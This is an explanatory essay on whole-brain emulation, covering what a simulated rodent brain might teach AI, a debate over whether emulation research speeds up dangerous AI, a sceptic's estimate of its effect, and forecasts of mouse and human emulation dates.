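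They might find at least three things. The most valuable would be a way to keep learning without losing earlier knowledge, as a mouse does when it learns a new maze and still remembers its nest. Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, point out that animals learn over seconds, hours and years, while a language model has one long training phase and then stops changing its weights. They say that attempts to make these models learn continually tend to damage what they learned before.

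Neuroscience might also help AI learn from less data. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by its early teens, while language models train on trillions. *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense* argues that efficient learning depends on starting with the right assumptions about the world, since no single method is efficient at every problem. An animal's genes must build some of those assumptions into its wiring. But an adult connectome combines that inherited wiring with changes from experience, and simulating it would not automatically separate the two. Engineers can also use the idea of inherited wiring without brain data. *Model Connectomes* (2025) describes language models that inherit a sparse pattern of connections from an earlier generation of models.

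Brains might also teach engineers to save energy. Zador and colleagues say that training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took over 1,000 megawatt-hours. A 20-watt human brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first twenty years, so the training used as much energy as nearly 300 brains do in that time. This comparison overstates the brain's advantage, because a company can copy a trained model as often as it likes, while each child has to learn from the start. Still, Zador and colleagues identify features of the brain worth investigating: neurons fire rarely, synapses may transmit only one spike in ten, and recurrent circuits somehow learn which earlier event caused a later result.

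Gershman accepts that biology may be a useful guide to saving energy. When Harvard set up an institute for research on natural and artificial intelligence, he suggested limiting its computers to the power of a light bulb, but the institute declined. This was a good suggestion, because researchers with unlimited electricity have little reason to look for how the brain saves energy.

These possibilities do not require a finished simulation. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argued that research towards brain emulation might produce brain-inspired AI first, since engineers could use some of the brain's methods before they could copy a whole brain. He thought such an AI might be more dangerous than either a faithful emulation or an AI designed from well-understood principles, because its builders could make it work without understanding it.

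### The argument that emulation research is harmful

Some people who fear that advanced AI could kill everyone have extended Bostrom's concern into a case against emulation research in general. They accept that a complete human emulation might be valuable, because it would start out with human values. Their argument is about what happens on the way there:

1. An emulation needs many parts, including models of each type of neuron, the wiring and the rules of learning. Some parts are much harder than others, so researchers will have useful partial emulations long before a complete one.
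2. If the partial emulations are not powerful, the project is still far from its goal. If they are, AI companies will want them.
3. Those companies are better at turning such ideas into products than emulation researchers are at finishing an emulation.
4. The research is therefore likely to speed up dangerous AI without ever producing the safe alternative.

Its supporters consider three ways round this. A project could in principle finish before anyone copied its results, but a very large scientific effort would have to stay secret for many years. A team could try to copy the brain without understanding any of it, but would probably have to fill gaps in its data by training the model to perform well, which would make the model more capable but no more human. Or the team could leave out learning, but a mind that can't form new memories would be little more useful than a language model.

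The argument's weak point is its second step, because partial emulations have not been powerful so far. The fly-wired networks that Cho's and Jin's teams built did better than the ordinary networks in the same studies, but neither team compared them with the best current AI. Supporters reply that partial emulations have been weak because emulation has made so little progress, and that the danger begins when it succeeds. At least one company, Flourish, seems to agree that there is something to find. It has reportedly raised $500 million, and one of its neuroscientists wants to collect data to discover the brain's "core algorithm".

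This argument and the hope that a rodent simulation would improve AI both depend on the prediction that an incomplete copy of a brain would reveal valuable algorithms. Any reason to doubt that prediction is therefore a reason to doubt both the benefits and the danger.

### Understanding the brain or copying it

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's algorithms, distinguishes understanding the brain from copying its tissue. He thinks copying alone cannot produce a working emulation. In his view, researchers could eventually build one by working out the algorithms, but they would know how to build superhuman AI long before they finished, and somebody would use or leak that knowledge. In practice, he expects AI developers to build superhuman AI first, without doing either.

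If Byrnes is right, simulating a rodent brain can't be a source of insight, because researchers would already need the insight to make the simulation work. Sandberg and Bostrom assume the opposite, that researchers can copy a brain from a database of its parts. Byrnes has nevertheless argued that connectomics, the mapping of the brain's connections, would be good for AI safety.

One reply is that researchers could combine the routes by simulating the fast electrical activity directly, seeing where the model fails and adding corrections based on experiments. But the failures would probably not be small and separate. If a model lacks the process that turns a day's experience into lasting memories, minor corrections will not replace that process, and data on processes that take a day are scarce.

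A more practical reply is that understanding the brain may take even longer than copying it. Researchers have found it hard to work out what a mouse's brain does during social behaviour, and a crude simulation would at least let them test their explanations. Detailed models of mouse neurons might also apply to human neurons, even if an explanation of mouse behaviour did not apply to humans.

Research on the fly supports parts of both positions. Shiu's team copied the fly's wiring and correctly predicted how its feeding circuit works, without first understanding the circuit. But for the same kind of model to learn, Minnick and colleagues had to supply a rule that other scientists had already discovered. Copying has worked best for fast responses, but AI researchers most want to understand learning.

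### How much $100 million might speed up AI

A sceptic of brain emulation tried in 2026 to put a number on all this. The estimate assumes that neuroscience speeds up AI by a certain fraction, and that each dollar of relevant neuroscience contributes equally. The time saved, in years, is then

$$\Delta t = F \times \frac{I}{S},$$

where *F* is neuroscience's share of AI progress, *I* is the amount invested in emulation and *S* is the world's yearly spending on neuroscience relevant to computation. The central estimate uses 3 percent for *F* and about $1.4 billion for *S*. An extra $100 million is 7 percent of a year's spending, and 3 percent of 7 percent of a year is 0.8 days. How far away advanced AI is makes no difference, because a longer wait gives neuroscience more time to contribute but makes the $100 million a smaller share of the total.

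The figure of 3 percent is a judgement based on two rough comparisons. The first uses a list of 20 major ideas in deep learning. Neuroscience strongly influenced two of them, weakly influenced five and had no influence on the other 13. If a weak influence counts as half, neuroscience's share is about a fifth, but nearly all of that is from before 2015, and the share over the past five years looks negligible. The second compares spending. The world spends perhaps $2 to $4 billion a year on relevant neuroscience, which is 1 to 4 percent of the $100 to $200 billion it spends on AI research. If neuroscience contributed much more than this to AI, AI companies would be foolish not to fund more of it.

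Neither comparison is very reliable. Most of the other items on the list build on the artificial neuron, yet the list gives it the same weight as an improved training method. Some classifications are also debatable. The list does not credit neuroscience for dropout, which switches off random units during training, but Hassabis and colleagues trace it to the randomness of real neurons. The comparison with spending assumes that companies fund research in proportion to its value, but they have little reason to pay for basic discoveries that competitors can use for free.

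The spending figure is uncertain as well. Estimates of *S* range from $0.5 billion to $4 billion, depending on what counts as relevant.

| Neuroscience's share of AI progress | Relevant spending per year | Time saved by $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2 billion | 0.2 days |
| 3% | $4 billion | 0.3 days |
| 3% | $1.4 billion | 0.8 days |
| 3% | $0.5 billion | 2.2 days |
| 10% | $1.4 billion | 2.6 days |
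| 10% | $1 billion | 3.7 days |

The 10 percent figure assumes a 20 percent chance per decade that neuroscience reveals something fundamental and saves AI developers five years, which averages to one year saved per decade. The sceptic calls this generous, but it is inconsistent with the central estimate of 3 percent. For the average to be that low, the chance of such a discovery could be at most 6 percent per decade, even if neuroscience contributed nothing else. A 20 percent chance implies using 10 percent for *F*, which more than triples the result.

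However, a discovery can't save five years if developers are about to build general AI without it. If general AI is five years away, the chance of a discovery in that time is about 10 percent, and it would come, on average, with two and a half years left. Neuroscience's share would then be at most 5 percent.

The assumption that every dollar is equally useful matters more. If money for emulation were ten times as likely to reveal a learning rule as other neuroscience funding, $100 million would save about 8 days at a share of 3 percent and 26 days at 10 percent. The evidence so far suggests it is less likely to, since most emulation projects produce static maps or models that cannot learn. Large projects may also be worth little until they are complete. The formula predicts that a mouse connectome costing $1.4 to $1.9 billion would save 11 to 15 days, but half a connectome might provide much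 less than half the benefit.

These changes move the answer from hours to weeks, but not to years. But an average can hide a small chance of a very large effect. A 1-in-2,300 chance of saving five years would also give the central estimate of 0.8 days. With the more generous allowance for a large discovery, the equivalent chance is about 1 in 700.

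## Forecasts of dates and why they differ

A simulated rodent brain can improve AI only if it arrives while AI researchers still have something to learn from it. Recent forecasts for simulating a mouse brain range from the 2030s to 2065, and forecasts for a human brain have ranged from 2019 to 2125. Forecasters often have different achievements in mind. Even when they mean the same one, they disagree about how much detail a model needs, who will pay for it and which technology trend to extend.

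### The promises for 2019 and 2023

In July 2009, Henry Markram claimed that researchers could build a detailed, functional artificial human brain within ten years, according to the BBC's *Artificial brain '10 years away'*. A few months later, Dharmendra Modha's team at IBM predicted that by 2019 the largest supercomputer would be able to simulate the basic elements of a human brain in real time. Scientific American noted that the two rivals apparently agreed on the date. But Modha was predicting only the size and speed of a network, not a functional brain like the one Markram promised.

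Both were wrong, though Modha came closer. By 2022, the Fudan team had run a network with as many neurons as a human brain, but it ran at least 65 times slower than real time. The largest rat model from Markram's project has 4.2 million neurons, about a twenty-thousandth of the number in a human brain, and it has no body to control.

Markram's promise grew into the Human Brain Project. According to Upworthy Science's *How the Human Brain Project Built a Mind of its Own*, he persuaded the European Commission to launch it in 2013, partly by arguing that it would lead to better drugs for mental disorders. The project aimed to simulate the entire human brain on a supercomputer by 2023. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* describes the aim as understanding the brain by modelling it. In 2014, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter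 criticising the project's direction and management, and the project changed its leadership the following year.

The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023 without simulating a human brain. Research Professional News' *The successes and setbacks of the Human Brain Project* reports that the project started with a budget of €1 billion and spent about €600 million. Its closing report, *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience*, lists 155 institutions in 19 countries and 3,137 publications.

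An independent panel nevertheless judged the project very positively, as EBRAINS's *Independent expert report* summarises. The foreword to the full assessment, *Human Brain Project*, credits the collaboration with "a paradigm shift in brain research". One of the main outcomes was EBRAINS itself, a shared set of data and software for neuroscientists. The panel was judging ten years of research, which could be useful even if the forecast was bad. The missing €400 million can't explain the failure, since nobody knew the wiring or the learning rules needed to simulate a working human brain. The Fudan team, working outside the project, reached the right network size a year before the deadline, but that would have met the goal only if size were all it required.

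### Forecasts from technology trends

Sandberg and Bostrom calculated only when the necessary computer would be affordable. Using their 2008 roadmap's estimates of the FLOP/s needed to emulate a human brain, they extended the trend in computing prices to find when $1 million would buy that much. For a model with compartments and ion channels, the date was 2033 if prices followed the supercomputer trend and 2068 if they followed the trend for ordinary computers. They concluded that if this level of detail is enough, a full human emulation should be possible before mid-century, and an emulation of a simple mammal one to two decades earlier. These are the earliest dates, and they hold only if scanning and neuroscience are ready in time.

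Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, added the other requirements. In this model, a human emulation arrives when the last of three things does:

$$T = \max(T_{\text{computer}},\ T_{\text{scanning}},\ T_{\text{neuroscience}})$$

Sandberg generated 100,000 scenarios, drawing the level of detail, the budget and the pace of research at random. In half of the scenarios that succeeded, the emulation arrived by 2064. Computers were the last requirement to arrive in 56 percent of cases, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent. He describes the inputs as largely his own guesses, so the model is mainly useful for showing which guesses matter.

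Sandberg's forecast depended heavily on the shape of the computing trend. He first assumed that progress would level off as chips approached physical limits. The economist Robin Hanson objected in *Computing Cost Floor Soon* that this made the cost of computing stop falling too early, at about 2040. Sandberg then tried a curve that never levels off, and the median moved half a century later, to 2115, because that curve follows the slow average of many decades and misses the faster progress after 2000. Another choice of data barely changed the median, which became 2059, but raised the share of scenarios that never succeed from 20 to 51 percent.

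Igarashi (2025), in *Future projections for mammalian whole-brain simulations based on technological trends*, used trends in supercomputers, cell-type classification, connectomics and recordings of brain activity to forecast when whole brains could be simulated at the cellular level. The forecast was around 2034 for a mouse, around 2044 for a marmoset and probably later for a human.

An earlier forecast from the same researcher was much more optimistic. Igarashi, Yamaura and Yamazaki (2019), in *Large-Scale Simulation of a Layered Cortical Sheet of Spiking Network Model*, simulated 6 billion neurons on Japan's K computer, more than a third of the number in the human cortex. They expected the exascale computers of the 2020s to run spiking simulations of the whole human brain. The 2025 forecast puts this at least fifteen years later, probably because it also depends on when measurements of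 real brains become available.

### Forecasts from researchers in the field

Schons expects an accurate emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as that of a fruit fly or a larval zebrafish, in three to eight years. If that succeeds, he expects the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these budgets and timelines optimistic, and says the costs could be up to ten times as high and that the mouse could take up to ten more years and the human 20 to 50 more.

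In May 2026, the Allen Institute gave the same estimate of three to eight years for the fish and the fly, and said a human emulation was likely "a few decades away". It gave no date for a mouse. The institute was reporting on the 2025 survey of the field that Schons led and Allen Institute researcher Anton Arkhipov co-wrote, so its forecast is not independent support for Schons.

Neuroscientists outside that group expect a much longer wait. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 of them in 2024. The median respondent gave a 50 percent chance of an emulated worm by 2045, a mouse by 2065 and a human by 2125. For the mouse, the median dates were 2045 for a 10 percent chance and 2095 for a 90 percent chance. Respondents chose from a list of dates that rose in ten-year steps to 2095 and then jumped to 2125, so the human date is especially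 rough. The survey invited two groups, and at most 12 percent of either group replied.

Under the survey's strict definition, a digital brain had to behave indistinguishably from the particular animal it copied, presumably including that animal's memories. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, built from many animals' data, so the mouse emulation he forecasts for the 2030s would not qualify.

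The sceptic who estimated that $100 million of emulation research would speed up AI by about a day broadly accepts Schons's dates, but takes them to refer to a frozen-weight model. Schons says any viable emulation must include activity-driven changes in wiring, so the two may disagree about what will exist by those dates.

Researchers who map wiring have set nearer deadlines. According to Schons, the NIH programme BRAIN CONNECTS aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a complete wiring map by 2033. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the 2025 survey, projects that mapping will cost around $1 per neuron by 2030.

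### Which achievement each forecaster means

The table groups the forecasts by achievement. A deadline is checkable if an outsider could tell whether somebody had met it.

| Achievement | Forecast | Target and date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right size | Modha, 2009 | Human brain in real time by 2019 | Missed; size reached in 2022, but not the speed |
| Right size | Diesmann, 2013 | Human brain on an exascale computer, by about 2023 | Size reached in 2026, without measured wiring |
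| Right size | Igarashi and colleagues, 2019 | Human brain on an exascale computer in the 2020s | Size reached in 2026, without measured wiring |
| Mapping | NIH | A thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 | Open, checkable |
| Mapping | *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* | About $1 per neuron by 2030 | Open, checkable |
| Matching activity | Igarashi, 2025 | Mouse around 2034, marmoset around 2044, human later | Open; checkable only with an agreed test |
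| Matching activity | The sceptic, 2026 | Human with frozen weights, late 2040s or later | Open |
| Learning and behaviour | Markram, 2009 | Working human brain by 2019 | Missed |
| Learning and behaviour | Human Brain Project, 2013 | Entire human brain by 2023 | Missed |
| Learning and behaviour | Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Simple mammal one to two decades before a human, human before 2050 | Open |
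| Learning and behaviour | Sandberg, 2014 | Human, median 2064 | Open |
| Learning and behaviour | Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2024 survey | Mouse 2065, human 2125 | Open |
| Learning and behaviour | Schons, 2026 | Fish or fly 2029–2034, mouse in the 2030s, human by the late 2040s | Open; fish and fly checkable |
| Learning and behaviour | Allen Institute, 2026 | Fish and fly 2029–2034, human in a few decades | Open; fish and fly checkable |
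| Usable principle | None | No specific date | – |

Some placements are judgements. Igarashi's "cellular level" refers to the model's level of detail, and a model could qualify without learning anything. The Human Brain Project's goal was similarly vague, but its promises about mental disorders make sense only if the simulated brain behaves like a real one.

Forecasts of simulation size have come true, though sometimes late. Meeting them takes only more computing power, which companies buy for other reasons. The Fugaku simulation, which Dueweke (2025) announced for the Allen Institute, is already a detailed model of the mouse cortex at the right size. Two deadlines for a working brain have passed and both were missed, but one founder set both, so the sample is small.

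The empty last row of the table matters most for AI. In 2010, Scientific American reported that some researchers expected reverse-engineering the brain to produce its first results, devices that could perceive and reason, within the decade. Forecasters since then have given dates for the emulation but have not estimated how long it would take to learn something useful from it.

### How one forecaster's mouse date moves

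Sandberg and Bostrom's figures show how far a date can move without a change of forecaster. If a dollar buys ten times as much computing every *d* years, then multiplying the computing needed by *k* delays the date by

$$\Delta t = d \log_{10} k.$$

The time computing per dollar takes to grow tenfold, *d*, is 6.4 years for ordinary computers and 3.7 years for supercomputers. In the roadmap, simulating a mouse brain takes a thousandth as much computing as simulating a human brain, so it becomes possible 19 years sooner on ordinary computers and 11 years sooner on supercomputers. Spending $1 billion instead of $1 million brings the date forward by the same amount. Applying these shifts to the roadmap's human dates gives the year in which somebody could first afford a computer that runs a mouse brain in real time.

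| Level of detail | $1 million, ordinary computers | $1 million, supercomputers | $1 billion, ordinary computers | $1 billion, supercomputers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking network | 2023 | 2008 | Before 2008 | Before 2008 |
| Compartments and ion channels | 2049 | 2022 | 2030 | 2011 |
| Concentrations of small molecules | 2068 | 2033 | 2049 | 2022 |

With a budget of $1 million, the choice of trend alone moves the date by 15 to 35 years. Eighteen years later, the trend for ordinary computers looks far more accurate. Nvidia released the H100 in 2022 for roughly $30,000, so $1 million bought about 33 of them, with a combined speed of 2.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s. The trend for ordinary computers predicts 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s for 2023, while the supercomputer trend predicts 10<sup>19</sup> for 2022, about 4,500 times too high.

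The level of detail can move the date even further. With $1 million and ordinary computers, simulating small molecules instead of a spiking network adds 45 years. Even models that fit the same description, "compartments and ion channels", can give very different dates. The moderate model of 2025 fits it but needs about 1,200 times less computing for a mouse than the model behind the 2049 date, which moves the $1 million date to about 2029.

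Neuroscientists can't yet settle which level is right. In the survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 70.5 percent agreed that long-term memories lie mainly in the connections between neurons and the strength of synapses. Yet a majority thought that reading a memory from a preserved brain would require knowing the types and locations of at least some individual molecules. If that majority is right, a modeller may have to measure much more than the wiring, even if the finished simulation can summarise the chemistry.

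Including learning only modestly delays the date when computers will be powerful enough for the simulation. On the trend for ordinary computers, a learning rule that doubles the arithmetic adds two years, and one that multiplies it by a hundred adds 13. The longer delay comes from neuroscience, because researchers would have to discover the rules. Sandberg's 2014 model assigns a standard deviation of 30 years to the time this kind of research takes. If researchers began serious work on the rules in 2030 and needed 30 years, a simulated mouse brain that learns would arrive in 2060, however cheap computers became.

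### Money and understanding

Some forecasts are conditional on funding, while others predict what will actually happen. Schons's dates depend on investments of about $100 million to emulate a small brain and $1 billion to emulate a mouse brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, and the sceptic puts spending on it in the low tens of millions of dollars a year. At $30 million a year, raising $1 billion would take 33 years, until 2059, which is close to the surveyed neuroscientists' median of 2065. The match may be a coincidence, but funding alone could explain most of the gap between Schons's dates and the survey's.

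Forecasters also disagree about whether researchers will understand the brain before or after they build a working copy. Schons expects understanding to come after. He quotes the physicist Richard Feynman's remark that he did not understand what he could not create, and hopes that building brains will teach researchers how they work. On this view, the date depends on machines, data and money, so it makes sense to extrapolate from trends in all three.

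If Steven Byrnes is right that copying tissue will not work unless researchers understand the brain's algorithms, the date depends on discoveries, which cannot be forecast by extending a trend. Sandberg and Bostrom are closer to Schons, but they concede that an emulation needs some functional understanding, because researchers have to recognise which data matter and test whether the model works. The worm is evidence for this, because a forecast based only on its wiring map and the computing needed to simulate it would have dated a working model to the last century.

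The order in which the requirements are met also affects how much warning people get. Sandberg points out that if sufficient computing power comes last, emulations of smaller animals will appear earlier and show that the method works. If the neuroscience comes last, computers will already be powerful enough, and a breakthrough could come suddenly after years without visible progress.

### What AI speeds up and what it doesn't

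AI has already shortened the digital steps of brain mapping, especially proofreading. Jain and Lichtman (2026) expect AI to drive much of the further progress in mapping wiring and in building models that predict what circuits do.

Physical steps limit how much AI can speed up brain mapping. Schons recounts that in 2023 Wellcome estimated it would take up to 17 years to map a mouse brain, including about five years of imaging with 20 electron microscopes. If AI made every other step instantaneous, the project would still take five years, making it only 3.4 times faster. More microscopes would shorten the imaging, but that depends on funding. Schons also doubts that gains from AI will multiply across a process with dozens of interdependent steps, many of which rely on skills that people learn over years in the lab.

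Tissue preparation also takes a minimum amount of time, for similar reasons. The sceptic estimates that processing a cubic millimetre of brain for expansion microscopy takes four to five days, mostly spent waiting for gels to set and chemicals to soak in. A laboratory can process hundreds of pieces at once, so the wait for one mouse brain need not be long. But if researchers discover afterwards that they failed to stain an important protein, they have to start again with another mouse. Experiments on learning are slow too, because neurons grown in a dish take one to three months to mature.

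These delays add up to months or a few years. The sceptic thinks that if superintelligent AI existed tomorrow, emulating a human brain would still take at least six months and more likely over a year, including tests on mice. This is compatible with Schons's caution about AI that helps scientists, because the sceptic is discussing AI that replaces them. The sceptic's estimate also implies that the quickest route to a mouse emulation might be to build general AI first, the reverse of the order that supporters of emulation hope for.

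Meanwhile, AI on conventional chips is improving quickly. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in November 2026 that the length of task models can complete half the time doubles about every 3.6 months. Length here means how long a skilled person would take, and most of the tasks involve software. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. At that pace, models would reach 2,000 hours, a working year, after about six more doublings, in the autumn of 2028. That is earlier than any recent forecast for simulating a mouse brain. However, the trend could slow, and reaching that length would not by itself amount to general intelligence.

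The sceptic expects general AI within 20 years and probably within five to ten (2031 to 2036). A mouse emulation in 2034 would fall inside that period, but engineers would then have to find a principle in it and build something that uses that principle. Thirty years passed between Hubel and Wiesel's first report and LeCun's trained convolutional network. Even a delay a tenth as long would push the benefit to 2037. A fly or fish emulation could come sooner but might not reveal how a mammal learns. On the present evidence, a rodent emulation will probably arrive too late to shape the first general AI.

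### When a late emulation would still matter

That conclusion depends on AI continuing to improve. Koene (2024), in *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI*, draws on former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that AI companies can't keep increasing their spending on computing this fast for long. If general AI doesn't arrive before that growth slows, it may take much longer. Koene treats brain emulation as a hedge against that outcome, because brains prove that general intelligence is possible.

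The hedge has to start early, because if mapping, modelling and testing a mouse brain take ten years, a funder who waits until AI has visibly stalled loses those ten years. A stall would also make it easier to identify what AI lacks. If AI systems could do almost everything except keep learning without forgetting, researchers would know to look for that ability in the mouse. But this argument supports work on learning rules much more than it supports a frozen-weight model of any size. Recent progress in AI also makes a stall look less likely than it did when Koene wrote in 2024.

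Energy efficiency would remain valuable even after general AI exists, because whoever runs it will still have to pay for electricity. The deadline for this goal is therefore much looser, since a chip that cut the cost of running AI tenfold would be as welcome in 2045 as in 2030. The savings would have to come from a principle that engineers could build into a new chip. The emulation itself would not save electricity, because a mouse brain running on 20 H100s at about 700 watts each would use 14 kilowatts, some 700,000 times as much as the mouse's own brain.

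By then, however, the emulation would compete with AI systems that design chips. They might find equally efficient designs without studying a brain, or work out the brain's methods from smaller experiments. A mouse emulation would be most useful if the brain's efficiency depends on many features working together, because a chip designer, or an experimenter studying one feature at a time, would be unlikely to find that combination.
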